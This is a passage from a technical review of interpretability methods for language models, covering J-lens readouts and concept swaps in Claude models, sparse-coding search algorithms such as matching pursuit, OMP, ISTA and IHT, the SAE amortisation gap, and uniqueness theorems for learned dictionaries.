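and measures how far an activation x is from F by projecting x onto the best of these spans. The accompanying text speaks of cones, but a span also allows negative coefficients. In the Mercedes-Benz example with k = 1, the formula gives three full lines instead of three half-lines.

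Gurnee and colleagues want to compare the J-space with other candidates, such as one built from a larger vocabulary. If d_F(x) is the distance from x to the nearest point of F, their distance between two candidates F and G is

Δ(F, G) = √(average of (d_F(x) − d_G(x))²)

with the average taken over real activations. Two dictionaries with no vectors in common can thus count as the same if they approximate activations equally well. But they can also count as the same when they capture different things. If every activation has two coordinates of equal size, the horizontal and vertical axes are equally far from all of them, so Δ is zero although the axes are perpendicular. Since the J-space leaves most of an activation unexplained, a small Δ is weak evidence that two candidates agree.

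The J-lens vectors are readout directions by construction, but they serve as feature directions in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that they are a subset of the model's feature directions, one per token. Treating a readout direction as a feature direction relies on the ordinary Euclidean inner product, so experiments that add J-lens vectors to activations are an important test of whether this works.

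### How many directions are active?

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many J-lens vectors an activation uses by approximating activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a growing number of these vectors. They stopped when adding another vector improved the approximation less than adding one from an equally large set of random directions would. This count is close to zero in the first third of the layers and levels off at a median of about 25 in the middle layers.

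With that many vectors, the J-space part explains at most 10 percent more of the variance in activations than random directions do. This is a measure of variance, not of how many dimensions that part occupies. Elie estimates that the vectors for 4,096 common tokens in open models are spread over roughly 200 to 600 effective directions, because related words have similar vectors.

For the same reason, 25 active vectors may represent fewer than 25 ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far ranked among the top 25 J-lens tokens in at least one middle layer, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared among the top tokens after the first few words, including words the model had not yet reached. The single idea "animals" apparently activates dozens of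 vectors.

### Swapping one concept for another

To find out whether the model uses the "spider" direction to answer a question about legs, Gurnee and colleagues exchange the amounts of two concepts in an activation. They place the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix V and compute

c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the two coefficients that bring the weighted sum of the vectors closest to h. An inner product with one vector would include interference from the other. For example, let v_spider = (1, 0, 0), v_ant = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 0, 5). The inner product of h with v_ant is 1.2, although the first two coordinates of h are twice those of v_spider. The pseudoinverse gives the coefficients 2 and 0. Swapping them gives h_new = (1.2, 1.6, 5). The third coordinate stays the same because it lies outside the plane of the two vectors.

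Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the model's activations at all positions changes the answer to 6, though neither word appears in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swapping in a random alternative from the same category produced the answer matching that alternative in 70 percent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

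If the vector represents the concept in general, it should also work in different questions. Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in 16 types of question, such as asking for a country's capital or its language. The answer changed as predicted in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none for number words. Most failures occurred where the original concept's J-lens vector was only weakly active. For numbers, the model may use a direction that differs from the J-lens vector, or may not use the J-space at all.

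### Is the J-space part special?

These swaps don't show whether other directions for the same concept would work equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without the J-lens by recording the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then used gradient pursuit, a method for finding sparse codes, to split each vector into a combination of 16 J-lens vectors (the J-space part) and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the variance.

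The test prompted the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. The researchers swapped the model's choice for another item along the J-lens vectors, the J-space parts or the remainders, and counted how often the new item was among the model's top five predictions for the next token.

A second test used 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step. The concept vector was now the average activation over prompts that implied the same intermediate step, minus the average over all intermediate steps. Its J-space part, made of 25 vectors, accounted for about 10 to 15 percent of the variance. A swap counted as a success only if the matching answer became the top token.

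| Directions used for the swap | Naming an item | Questions with an unstated step |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-lens coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

The last row is a control. Changing the remainder might cause later layers to recompute the concept and write it into the J-space, which would then change the answer. To prevent this, the researchers clamped the concept's J-lens coordinates at every position and layer to their values from an unmodified run. Changing the remainder then had almost no effect on the answer, so its influence seems to pass through the J-space.

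The naming test favors the J-space in two ways. J-lens vectors are by definition the directions that make the model more likely to say a word, and the test measures whether it says that word. The researchers also rescaled all changes to the same size. A part with 6 to 7 percent of the variance has about a quarter of the full vector's length, so rescaling made it about four times as strong relative to the rest. The 59 and 5 percent figures therefore compare the parts' effects at equal length rather than at their natural sizes.

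The unstated-step test is more convincing because the answer is a different word from the swapped concept. In that test, the remainder succeeded in 28 percent of trials, so it clearly has an effect. The clamping control suggests that this effect goes through the J-space, but clamping also holds the original concept at full strength in every layer, which could mask a weaker independent route.

Other experiments show that a concept has representations besides its J-lens vector. In a test using eight passages in various languages, swapping the J-lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" led Sonnet 4.5 to name French as the language of a Spanish passage and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. Yet when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-space as an approximation of a "global workspace", a store proposed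 in neuroscience whose contents are available to many processes at once.

### Concepts without a token

The J-lens can label a concept only if a single token names it. When Sonnet 4.5 read a scenario that offered an opportunity for blackmail, the readout contained only the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues tried to overcome this with a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write short passages that the word would naturally continue, averaged the activations at the end of those passages, and subtracted the average for other words. They then multiplied the result by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, as on the right side of Stein's lemma.

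The template lens could read out the whole word "blackmail". Swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. Swapping only the first fragments of the names could not do this. But like the tuned lens, the template lens is a fitted linear predictor and tends to give the answer too early.

Adding more words to a readout doesn't show how they relate to each other. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show what has eight of what. This is the binding problem again. Gurnee and colleagues think the model may organise its concepts in ways that a list of tokens can't capture.

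### Noise and the early layers

Some J-lens readouts make no sense, especially in the first third of the layers. Either those layers contain little that the model could put into words, or the J-lens fails to read what is there. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* provides evidence that the method causes at least part of the problem.

The J-lens multiplies the whole activation by a derivative, although a derivative describes only small changes. Many models use the activation function SiLU, which multiplies its input z by a factor σ(z) between 0 and 1. At z = 2, the output is 1.76 and the derivative is 1.09, so multiplying the input by the derivative gives 2.18, which is too high. The R-lens treats σ(z) as a constant during backpropagation, so the slope is 0.88 and the product equals the true output of 1.76. It also holds the scale factor in normalisation constant and halves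 the gradients where the model multiplies two signals, since ordinary gradients would count the product twice. The resulting derivatives match the model's computation on each text more closely, but the R-lens still averages them across texts into one matrix per layer.

When a model is asked for the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appears at the word "sushi" at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the J-lens. The early reading could partly reflect an association already in the word's embedding. But on 30 questions with an intermediate step, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept from the first half of the layers lowered accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction did, in nearly all the models tested. The R-lens also recovered more intermediate concepts than the J-lens in every model except the smallest one of each of two types.

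Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a further refinement, the J++ lens. They group the activations at each layer into clusters, compute an average Jacobian for each cluster, and combine these averages using learned weights, which mostly discard clusters with poor readouts. The J++ lens also includes the R-lens's corrections and filters out spurious tokens. In their preliminary tests, it found intermediate concepts more reliably than either predecessor. The J++ lens is still a single linear map per layer, so it cannot adapt to an individual text.

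### Results on open models

According to the invited review, the evidence for a shared store of intermediate concepts is persuasive, but the J-lens probably misses some concepts and produces many false positives. The review recommends the method more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. Noise is likely to do more harm in interventions than in readouts, because subtracting an imperfect direction removes only part of the concept, and adding it also adds the error.

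The reviewer's team fitted a J-lens to the open model Qwen 3.6 27B using 25 passages. They reproduced the results on misspelled words and on non-English prompts with English intermediates, and found a weak positive effect for naming items. The experiments on planned rhymes and arithmetic failed, possibly because of experimenter error or a weaker model, according to the review.

Questions with an intermediate step gave an ambiguous result. According to the review, the direction for "Paris" may be roughly "France" plus "capital city", in which case swapping "France" would partly swap the answer itself, with no intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues had tested this by swapping at different depths. In Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate concept began to work a median of about 17 percent earlier than swaps of the answer, which suggests two separate steps. In Qwen, swapping the answer was always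 more effective, so overlap between the directions could still explain the result. According to the review, the questions Qwen could answer were probably too easy.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The main measure was how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. That measure is a poor test of what the J-lens is meant to do, and Gurnee and colleagues also found that it predicted the next token worse than either of the other lenses. But on GPT-2 the J-lens was also worse than the logit lens at predicting the following five tokens, where its use of later positions should have helped. GPT-2 medium has only 355 million parameters, and the experiments did not test whether the J-lens reveals unstated intermediate concepts.

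## Given a dictionary, how are the active features found?

A dictionary lists the possible features, but finding which ones are active requires computing a sparse code z for each activation h. If the columns of A are the unit-length feature directions, z is the vector with at most k non-zero coefficients that minimizes |h − Az|².

As Mendoza-Smith notes, this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. A dictionary of a million directions contains about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ sets of 20, far too many to try. Practical methods therefore take shortcuts, and different shortcuts can select different features for the same activation.

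### Thresholds and the top k

The method that requires the least computation takes the inner product of h with every dictionary direction and keeps either the values above a threshold or the k largest. It makes one pass over the dictionary, which takes md multiplications. Standard SAE encoders do the same, except that they learn separate readout directions.

A threshold finds the right features only if every active feature's reading is above it and every absent feature's reading is below it. Vompa shows that such a threshold exists if the smallest active coefficient exceeds the sum of the largest interference on an absent feature and the largest interference on an active one. If each can reach 0.3, every active coefficient must exceed 0.6 for this guarantee to hold.

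Here is a case where the method fails. Take three directions

d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0), d₃ = (0, 0, 1)

and the activation h = 2d₁ + d₃ = (2, 0, 1). The inner products are 2, 1.6 and 1, so the top two are d₁ and d₂. The reading for d₂ is pure interference from d₁, yet it exceeds the true reading for d₃. No threshold helps, because any threshold low enough to admit d₃ also admits d₂. Recalculating the coefficients doesn't help either. The best fit using d₁ and d₂ is 2d₁ + 0d₂, which leaves out d₃ altogether.

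Separate readout directions would solve this example, but only because there are no more features than dimensions.

### Adding one feature at a time

Matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang introduced in 1993, avoids the error by subtracting each feature before looking for the next:

1. Set every coefficient to zero and let the residual r equal h.
2. Find the direction aᵢ whose inner product with r is largest in absolute value.
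3. Add aᵢ·r to the coefficient zᵢ, and subtract (aᵢ·r)aᵢ from r.
4. Return to step 2 until k steps are complete or the residual is small enough.

In the example, the first step selects d₁ with coefficient 2, which leaves the residual (0, 0, 1). Removing d₁ also removes the interference on d₂, so the second step selects d₃ and the code is exact. This takes k passes over the dictionary instead of one.

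Each step shortens the residual, or at worst leaves it unchanged. But the new residual is perpendicular only to the direction just selected, so the method may have to return to earlier ones. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) prevents this by refitting all the coefficients after each selection. If S is the set of directions selected so far and A_S holds those columns of A, the update is

z_S = A_S⁺h

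r = h − A_S z_S

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which gives the least-squares fit. The residual is now perpendicular to everything in S. Mendoza-Smith compared several search methods on his dictionaries, in which each direction has only a few non-zero coordinates, and OMP improved reconstruction the most. Those dictionaries also make each pass cheaper. With seven non-zero coordinates per direction, an inner product takes seven multiplications instead of about 2,000.

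Gradient pursuit replaces the full refit with a single step in the best direction. After adding a new feature to S, it computes

g = A_Sᵀr

α = |g|² / |A_S g|²

and then adds αg to the coefficients and subtracts αA_S g from the residual. This avoids solving a least-squares problem at each step and runs well on the chips used for AI. Gurnee and colleagues used a non-negative version in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to split activations into J-lens vectors. They note that it usually gives a less redundant list than the top k inner products. That is to be expected when many tokens have similar vectors, since subtracting "spider" also removes most of the reading for "spiders".

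### An exact code can be the wrong one

Now take three directions in a plane

e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (0, 1), e₃ = (0.71, 0.71)

and build h = e₁ + 0.8e₂ = (1, 0.8). The inner products are 1, 0.8 and 1.27, so OMP starts with e₃, which is not in the code used to build h. The residual is (0.1, −0.1). If coefficients must be non-negative, the next choice is e₁, and refitting gives

h = 0.2e₁ + 1.13e₃

Like the original, this code is exact and has two positive coefficients. In the Mercedes-Benz frame, only one code was both non-negative and sparse, because the wedges between neighbouring directions don't overlap. Here e₃ lies inside the wedge between e₁ and e₂, so h lies in two wedges. A better search can't determine which code is the original, because both solve the stated problem exactly.

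### Revising all the coefficients together

A pursuit method never removes a direction from its set, so an early mistake can persist. L1 minimisation, also known as the lasso, adjusts all the coefficients together to minimise

½|h − Az|² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|)

This objective has no false minima in which a search could get stuck. The standard algorithm is ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. It repeats the update

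z ← soft(z + ηAᵀ(h − Az), ηλ)

where η is a step size and soft(x, t) moves every entry of x towards zero by t, stopping at zero. The term Aᵀ(h − Az) contains the inner products of the residual with every direction. A faster version, FISTA, adds momentum. If the code starts at zero and coefficients can't be negative, the first ISTA step has the same form as a ReLU encoder, with inner products, a negative bias and a cut-off at zero.

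In the three-dimensional example with λ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, the first step gives the absent feature d₂ a coefficient of 0.75. Later steps reduce it until it reaches zero at step 28. The final code, 1.9d₁ + 0.9d₃, has the right features, but the L1 penalty has shrunk their coefficients. For h = e₁ + 0.8e₂, the L1 penalty favours the wrong code, because that code's coefficients add up to 1.33 and the correct code's add up to 1.8.

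Iterative hard thresholding (IHT) uses the same correction but keeps the k largest coefficients unchanged and sets the rest to zero:

z ← top_k(z + ηAᵀ(h − Az))

In the example, it starts with d₁ and d₂, like the top-k method, but replaces d₂ with d₃ at step 7 and then converges to the exact code.

| Method | Passes over the dictionary | Code found for h = 2d₁ + d₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Top k | 1 | 2d₁ + 1.6d₂ |
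| Matching pursuit | k | 2d₁ + d₃ |
| OMP | k, plus a least-squares fit at each step | 2d₁ + d₃ |
| Gradient pursuit | k, plus a gradient step each time | 2d₁ + d₃ |
| ISTA (λ = 0.1) | One or two per iteration | 1.9d₁ + 0.9d₃ |
| IHT | One or two per iteration | 2d₁ + d₃ |

### When does the search succeed?

The simplest guarantees depend on the dictionary's coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different directions. Suppose that k features are active and the largest coefficient is c. The reading of that feature is at least c − (k − 1)μc, because each of the others can lower it by at most μc. The reading of an absent feature is at most kμc. So the first choice of OMP is an active feature whenever

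(2k − 1)μ < 1

The residual is then still a combination of active features, so the same argument applies to every later step.

The top-k method has a stricter condition, because interference from the largest active coefficient can hide the smallest. If ρ is the ratio of the smallest to the largest, the method is certain to succeed when (2k − 1)μ < ρ. With coefficients of 10 and 1, the permitted overlap is a tenth of what it is for OMP. Pursuit methods therefore help most when a few features are much stronger than the rest.

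Even the OMP condition is hard to meet. With 20 active features, μ must be below 0.026. Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the most similar pair has an inner product of about 0.11, so the guarantee covers only about five active features. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the three-dimensional example, μ is 0.8, far too high for the guarantee, but OMP still finds the right code.

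A more powerful guarantee for L1 minimisation uses the restricted isometry property. A dictionary has this property for s features, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)|z|² ≤ |Az|² ≤ (1 + δ)|z|²

for every code z with at most s non-zero coefficients. The property ensures that different sparse codes produce clearly different activations. If it holds for 2k features with δ below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, L1 minimisation recovers every code with k active features, and small amounts of noise cause only small errors. Random dictionaries satisfy the condition once d is of order k log(m/k), the compressed-sensing figure given earlier.

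Learned dictionaries have no such guarantee. Mendoza-Smith points out that checking the property is NP-hard, and he presents his recovery theorems as motivation for his design, not as guarantees for the dictionaries he trained. It is sometimes easy to show that a dictionary lacks the property, because two directions with a cosine above 0.41 are enough to violate it. The difference between them is too short. SAEs often contain latents more similar than this, such as those for related kinds of base64 text. The theorems explain why a search can work, but they don't guarantee that the code found for any particular activation in a real model is correct.

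### The amortisation gap

Running a search for every activation takes a lot of computation. An SAE instead learns an encoder during training, then computes each code in a single encoder pass, which statisticians call amortised inference. The amortisation gap is how much worse the encoder's code scores than the best possible code for the same activation. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for each activation.

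O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that an encoder consisting of one linear map and a ReLU can't meet this standard for every sparse code when features outnumber dimensions. The proof generalises the earlier argument about the Mercedes-Benz frame. Let Pᵢⱼ be the encoder's reading for feature i, before the ReLU, when only feature j is active, with value 1. Every Pᵢᵢ must be 1, and all other entries must be zero or negative so that the ReLU removes them. If i and j are both active with value 1, the reading for i is 1 + Pᵢⱼ, which must still equal 1, so Pᵢⱼ must be zero. This holds for every pair, so P is the identity matrix, which has rank m. But the readings come from a d-dimensional activation, so the rank of P can't exceed d, which is less than m.

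The theorem is about recovering every possible code exactly. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that it is compatible with earlier proofs that simple encoders recover most randomly drawn codes. The theorem therefore proves that a gap exists, but not that the gap matters in practice.

Their experiments give some idea of its size. They generated data from 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time, and scored each method by the correlation between true and recovered coefficients. Given the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10 percent higher than the SAE encoder, and optimising the coefficients separately for each activation scored highest. In another test, where the encoders were trained directly on the true coefficients, the hidden layer's advantage was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

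Google DeepMind's 2024 *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* replaced the encoders of trained SAEs with gradient pursuit but kept their dictionaries. For a one-layer language model, the new codes preserved much more of the model's performance at the same sparsity. Gradient pursuit did very poorly with a random dictionary, so the gains depended on the learned directions. The researchers inspected a few features by hand and found no obvious difference in interpretability between the two methods' activations.

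O'Neill and colleagues compared interpretability on a larger scale, using GPT-2 Small and dictionaries of 16,896 directions. GPT-4o scored 500 features per method in a describe-and-predict test like the one Cunningham and colleagues used. Features from an SAE and from iterative sparse coding had median scores of about 0.6, while those from an encoder with a hidden layer reached 0.83. Sparse coding had no clear advantage over the SAE despite its better search, and O'Neill and colleagues suspect that poor training held it back. They have no firm explanation for the hidden layer's higher score. Each method learned its own dictionary, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder.

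Google DeepMind shared Bricken and colleagues' worry that a stronger search might find features the model itself can't access, but thought the risk was smaller when the dictionary comes from an ordinary SAE. Vompa argues against this worry by noting that other researchers have proved transformers can implement iterative recovery algorithms across their layers, so a model could use features that a one-pass encoder misses. The proof shows only that such a transformer is possible, and it is unknown whether trained language models work this way.

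### Building the search into the encoder

If a search finds better codes than a single pass, it can also be used during training, so that the dictionary adapts to it. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) did this with matching pursuit in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. Their MP-SAE has no separate encoder weights. It runs matching pursuit for a fixed number of steps, and training adjusts the dictionary to reduce the final error.

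MP-SAE is designed for hierarchical features, such as "animal" and "dog", where directions at different levels are perpendicular but those at the same level may overlap. In artificial data with 20 such features, ordinary and BatchTopK SAEs mixed parent directions into the latents for their children. Matryoshka SAEs sometimes avoided this but distorted the relations between siblings. MP-SAE exactly recovered the dictionary and the codes when siblings had a correlation of 0 or 0.3, but only partly at 0.6. At 0.9, it kept the hierarchy but lost the similarity between siblings. The data had as many dimensions as features, so this experiment tests hierarchy but not superposition.

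On four image models, MP-SAE explained more variance than the other designs at the same sparsity. Costa and colleagues also measured the Babel function, which is the largest total overlap between one direction and any r others. Across the whole dictionary, MP-SAE's directions overlapped more than those of standard SAEs, but the directions active together on a given input overlapped less. Matching pursuit encourages this pattern because selecting one direction leaves little in the residual for its near-duplicates to explain. The search can therefore work with a dictionary that contains many similar directions, as long as they are rarely needed together.

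Matching pursuit needs about one step per active feature. In Vompa's IHT-SAE, the number of steps doesn't depend on the number of active features. It starts with the code from a TopK encoder and applies the IHT update several times, with a learned step size for each iteration. Vompa compared the designs on an image model (CLIP) and a language model (Qwen3-4B), using 32 active latents. The table gives the variance explained and the increase in the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.

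| Encoder | CLIP: variance explained | CLIP: added loss | Qwen3-4B: variance explained | Qwen3-4B: added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 70.0% | 0.056 | 99.89% | 0.100 |
| IHT, 4 iterations | 75.1% | 0.029 | 99.89% | 0.098 |
| IHT, 16 iterations | 75.8% | 0.026 | 99.88% | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 76.2% | 0.020 | 99.90% | 0.041 |

Both kinds of search helped on CLIP. On Qwen, matching pursuit cut the added loss by more than half, but 16 iterations of IHT increased it, despite using about as much computation. Vompa attributes the difference to a few extremely large coefficients in the language model's activations, which matching pursuit can subtract first. The image model's coefficients are more even. This explanation agrees with the condition for the top-k method, which becomes stricter as coefficients grow more unequal. As in the comparison of BatchTopK with JumpReLU,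 reconstruction quality poorly predicts the effect on the model.

Search can be feasible for large models despite the computation it requires. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* builds its dictionary from actual activations, adding one whenever matching pursuit reconstructs it too poorly from those already included. Building the dictionary takes about 1 percent of the time needed to train an SAE, and the method has been practical on Llama-3.1 models with up to 405 billion parameters.

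### New combinations of features

An encoder learns from the combinations of features in its training data. Suppose feature 1 always appears with feature 2 during training. The encoder can then use evidence of feature 2 to detect feature 1, and will fail when feature 1 appears with feature 3 instead. A search that uses only the activation and the dictionary doesn't rely on such correlations.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, withholding certain combinations of features during training. They used each method's codes to predict whether one feature's value was above 0.5. With the true dictionary, predictions from FISTA's codes were about 97 percent accurate on the withheld combinations, for every dictionary size from 50 to 10,000 features. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over a linear probe on the raw activations.

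Replacing the SAE's encoder with FISTA while keeping its dictionary made little difference, because the learned directions were substantially wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also trained dictionaries by the classical method, which alternates between finding codes with FISTA and updating the directions. With up to 500 features, this method beat the linear probe on new combinations, scoring 92 percent to the probe's 83 percent. With 5,000 features it also failed, and its directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true directions.

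This is compatible with Google DeepMind's finding that a better search improves the codes from an SAE's dictionary. Google DeepMind measured how well the reconstructions preserved a model's performance, while Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured whether the codes matched the true features. When the dictionary's directions are wrong, a better search can improve the reconstruction without making the codes match the true features better. The results of O'Neill and colleagues fit this explanation, because search clearly helped when the dictionary was correct. For current SAEs, learning better directions is therefore probably more urgent than finding better codes.

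The evidence from real models is much weaker. Across eight text-classification tasks on Gemma 2 2B, classical dictionary learning averaged 95.8 percent, a linear probe 95.6 percent and a TopK SAE 94.6 percent. These gaps are small, and none of the tasks withheld known combinations of features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say no public natural-language benchmark does this.

### How many features are active?

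All these methods need a rule for when to stop. A researcher can fix k, choose a penalty λ, or continue until the error is small enough. Gurnee and colleagues call their choice of k for the J-space "somewhat arbitrary".

The best k for training may also differ from the best k for decomposing activations. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the dictionary from an SAE with an average of 99 active latents gave the best results even when gradient pursuit used far fewer. Pursuit methods make it easy to change k after training, because the first ten selections are the same whether the search stops at ten or continues to 30. MP-SAE therefore seems to avoid the overfitting to k that affects TopK SAEs. In a small language model trained on children's stories, Costa and colleagues found that MP-SAE's error kept falling when they allowed more than the 100 latents used in training.

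Counting active features also requires deciding how to treat small coefficients. The sparse-coding method that O'Neill and colleagues ran on GPT-2 produced no coefficients of exactly zero, so by a strict count every feature was active on every token. Ignoring values below 0.00001 reduced the average to about 19 active features per token. These tiny values are probably by-products of stopping the optimisation early, but larger ones can be ambiguous too. For one interpretable latent, Google DeepMind compared the coefficients from the SAE's encoder with those from gradient pursuit. The two agreed closely when the latent was strongly active but were barely correlated when it was weakly active. The researchers could not tell whether the weak activations were noise or real features that the methods detect differently.

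A weak coefficient is more credible if several search methods find it and if removing it changes the model's output in the expected way. Its size alone is a poor guide. In the code 0.2e₁ + 1.13e₃, dropping the small coefficient raises the squared reconstruction error by only 2.4 percent of the squared length of h, but it would leave e₃ as the only active feature even though h was built from e₁ and e₂.

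## Is there only one right dictionary?

The search methods above assume we already have the dictionary. But if two different dictionaries reconstructed the same activations equally well, we couldn't tell from reconstruction quality which of them, if either, lists the model's features. Mathematicians call a dictionary identifiable if the data determine it uniquely.

We can list a dictionary's directions in any order, and we can double a direction's length if we halve its coefficients, without changing the activations they reconstruct. These ambiguities are unavoidable and harmless, so we count two dictionaries as the same if they differ only in these ways.

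### Classical uniqueness theorems

Suppose every activation is an exact sum of at most k of m feature directions. Hillar and Sommer showed in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) that enough varied activations then determine both the dictionary and the codes. Their main requirement, the spark condition, is that two different codes with at most k non-zero coefficients never produce the same activation. This requires any 2k directions to be linearly independent, so d must be at least 2k. The Mercedes-Benz frame fails this condition for k = 2 because the codes (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1) give the same activation.

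The case k = 2 shows why the theorem is plausible. Every activation then lies in a plane spanned by two feature directions. A rival dictionary of the same size has only finitely many pairs of directions, so if the plane of a₁ and a₂ contains enough activations, some rival pair must span a plane containing two of them that point in different directions, and that must be the same plane. By the same argument, another rival pair spans the plane of a₁ and a₃. These two planes meet only in the line through a₁. If the rival also satisfies the spark condition, two of its planes can meet in a line only if they share a direction, so one of its directions lies along a₁. Hillar and Sommer proved the same conclusion without assuming that the rival satisfies the condition.

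The theorem needs a lot of data. Drawing k + 1 random activations from every possible set of k features is enough, but that means about 650,000 activations for 100 features with three active, and nearly 10¹⁰³ for a million features with 20 active.

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) relaxes several of these conditions. Its theorem allows noise, and the error in the recovered directions grows at most in proportion to the noise. It also doesn't need every combination of features to occur. A feature can be identified if it is the only one common to all the observed combinations that contain it. For example, if we arrange 10,000 features in a square grid, the 100 rows and 100 columns are enough, because each feature is the only one in both its row and its column. If the learned dictionary has 500 directions too many, it still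 contains at least 9,500 of the true ones. However, the proof requires an astronomical number of activations from each combination.

All these results concern dictionaries that rebuild the data almost exactly with the correct k. The SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 left more than a fifth of the variance unexplained, and nobody knows the correct k for a language model.

### Atomic features

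Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, ask what happens when the rival dictionary can differ in size and sparsity. They postulate that every text's representation is exactly f = Az, as defined earlier, with M unit-length directions and at most K non-zero coefficients, all positive. The directions must also satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property, which requires that |Av| ≥ γ|v| for some fixed γ > 0 and every v with at most 2K non-zero entries. Peng and colleagues call the features in z atomic, or atoms.

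Their first theorem also requires the texts to be rich. For every set of K atoms, there must be texts that activate those atoms in such varied proportions that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the resulting codes. Now take a rival dictionary with m directions and at most k active features per text, which satisfies the same isometry condition and reproduces every representation exactly. It must be identical to the atomic dictionary if any of these holds:

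- m = M and k = K
- k < K
- m < M and k < 2K

So no exact dictionary is sparser than the atomic one, and any smaller one must allow at least twice as many active features. But the theorem doesn't rule out an equally sparse dictionary with more than M directions. This gap matters in practice because M is unknown.

Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree", which saves effort on most days. To describe a tree standing alone, this person has to invent a second word, "nosidewalk", and say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". The vocabulary is now as large as one with "tree" and "sidewalk", but it needs two words for a lone tree instead of one. It also can't describe a sidewalk without a tree, because coefficients can't be negative.

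The proof that smaller dictionaries must use more directions per mixture starts by linking each atom to the rival directions needed to write it. Given richness, a single set of k rival directions must cover every mixture of a given K atoms, so any K atoms link to at most k rivals between them. Any group of up to 2K atoms is linearly independent, so it must link to at least as many rivals as it has members. Peng and colleagues show that if k is below 2K, these two facts imply that each atom can be paired with a different rival, so the rival dictionary has at least M directions.

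For almost every choice of M atomic directions in d dimensions, using a smaller dictionary far more than doubles the number of active features needed on some text. A dictionary with M′ directions needs at least 1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M of them. In 4,096 dimensions, removing a tenth of the directions means that some text needs at least 411 active features.

Peng and colleagues have checked their theorems in the proof-checking language Lean, but real models may not satisfy the assumptions. The richness assumption requires every set of K atoms to occur without any others. This is doubtful for language, because a text about dogs is always about animals, so a set with an atom for dogs but none for animals would not occur on its own.

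### Why larger dictionaries should add features

Real SAEs have too few latents and rebuild activations imperfectly, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply to them. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active, and number the atoms from most to least common. An SAE with m latents recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C(pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M)

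The sum on the right is the total probability of the atoms left out if the SAE kept only the m most common ones. As m grows, the sum shrinks and more atoms pass the test. The constant C doesn't depend on m or M. An atom is recovered if the SAE has a latent that points in nearly the same direction and is active on nearly the same texts.

The principle requires each text to activate exactly K atoms and the SAE to use the same K. Whenever one atom is active, any other must have at least some fixed chance of being absent. The coefficients must spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. The SAE's loss must also be within a constant factor of the best possible for its size, which training may not achieve.

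The guarantee is weak even when these conditions hold. If the probability of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms the guarantee covers grows only like √m, where m is the number of latents. For 131,072 latents, √m is about 360. Word frequencies in English fall off roughly like 1/i, and if features do the same, the theorem guarantees nothing useful. Simulated SAEs did much better than the guarantee, which suggests that a stronger theorem may be possible.

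### Tests on two embedding models

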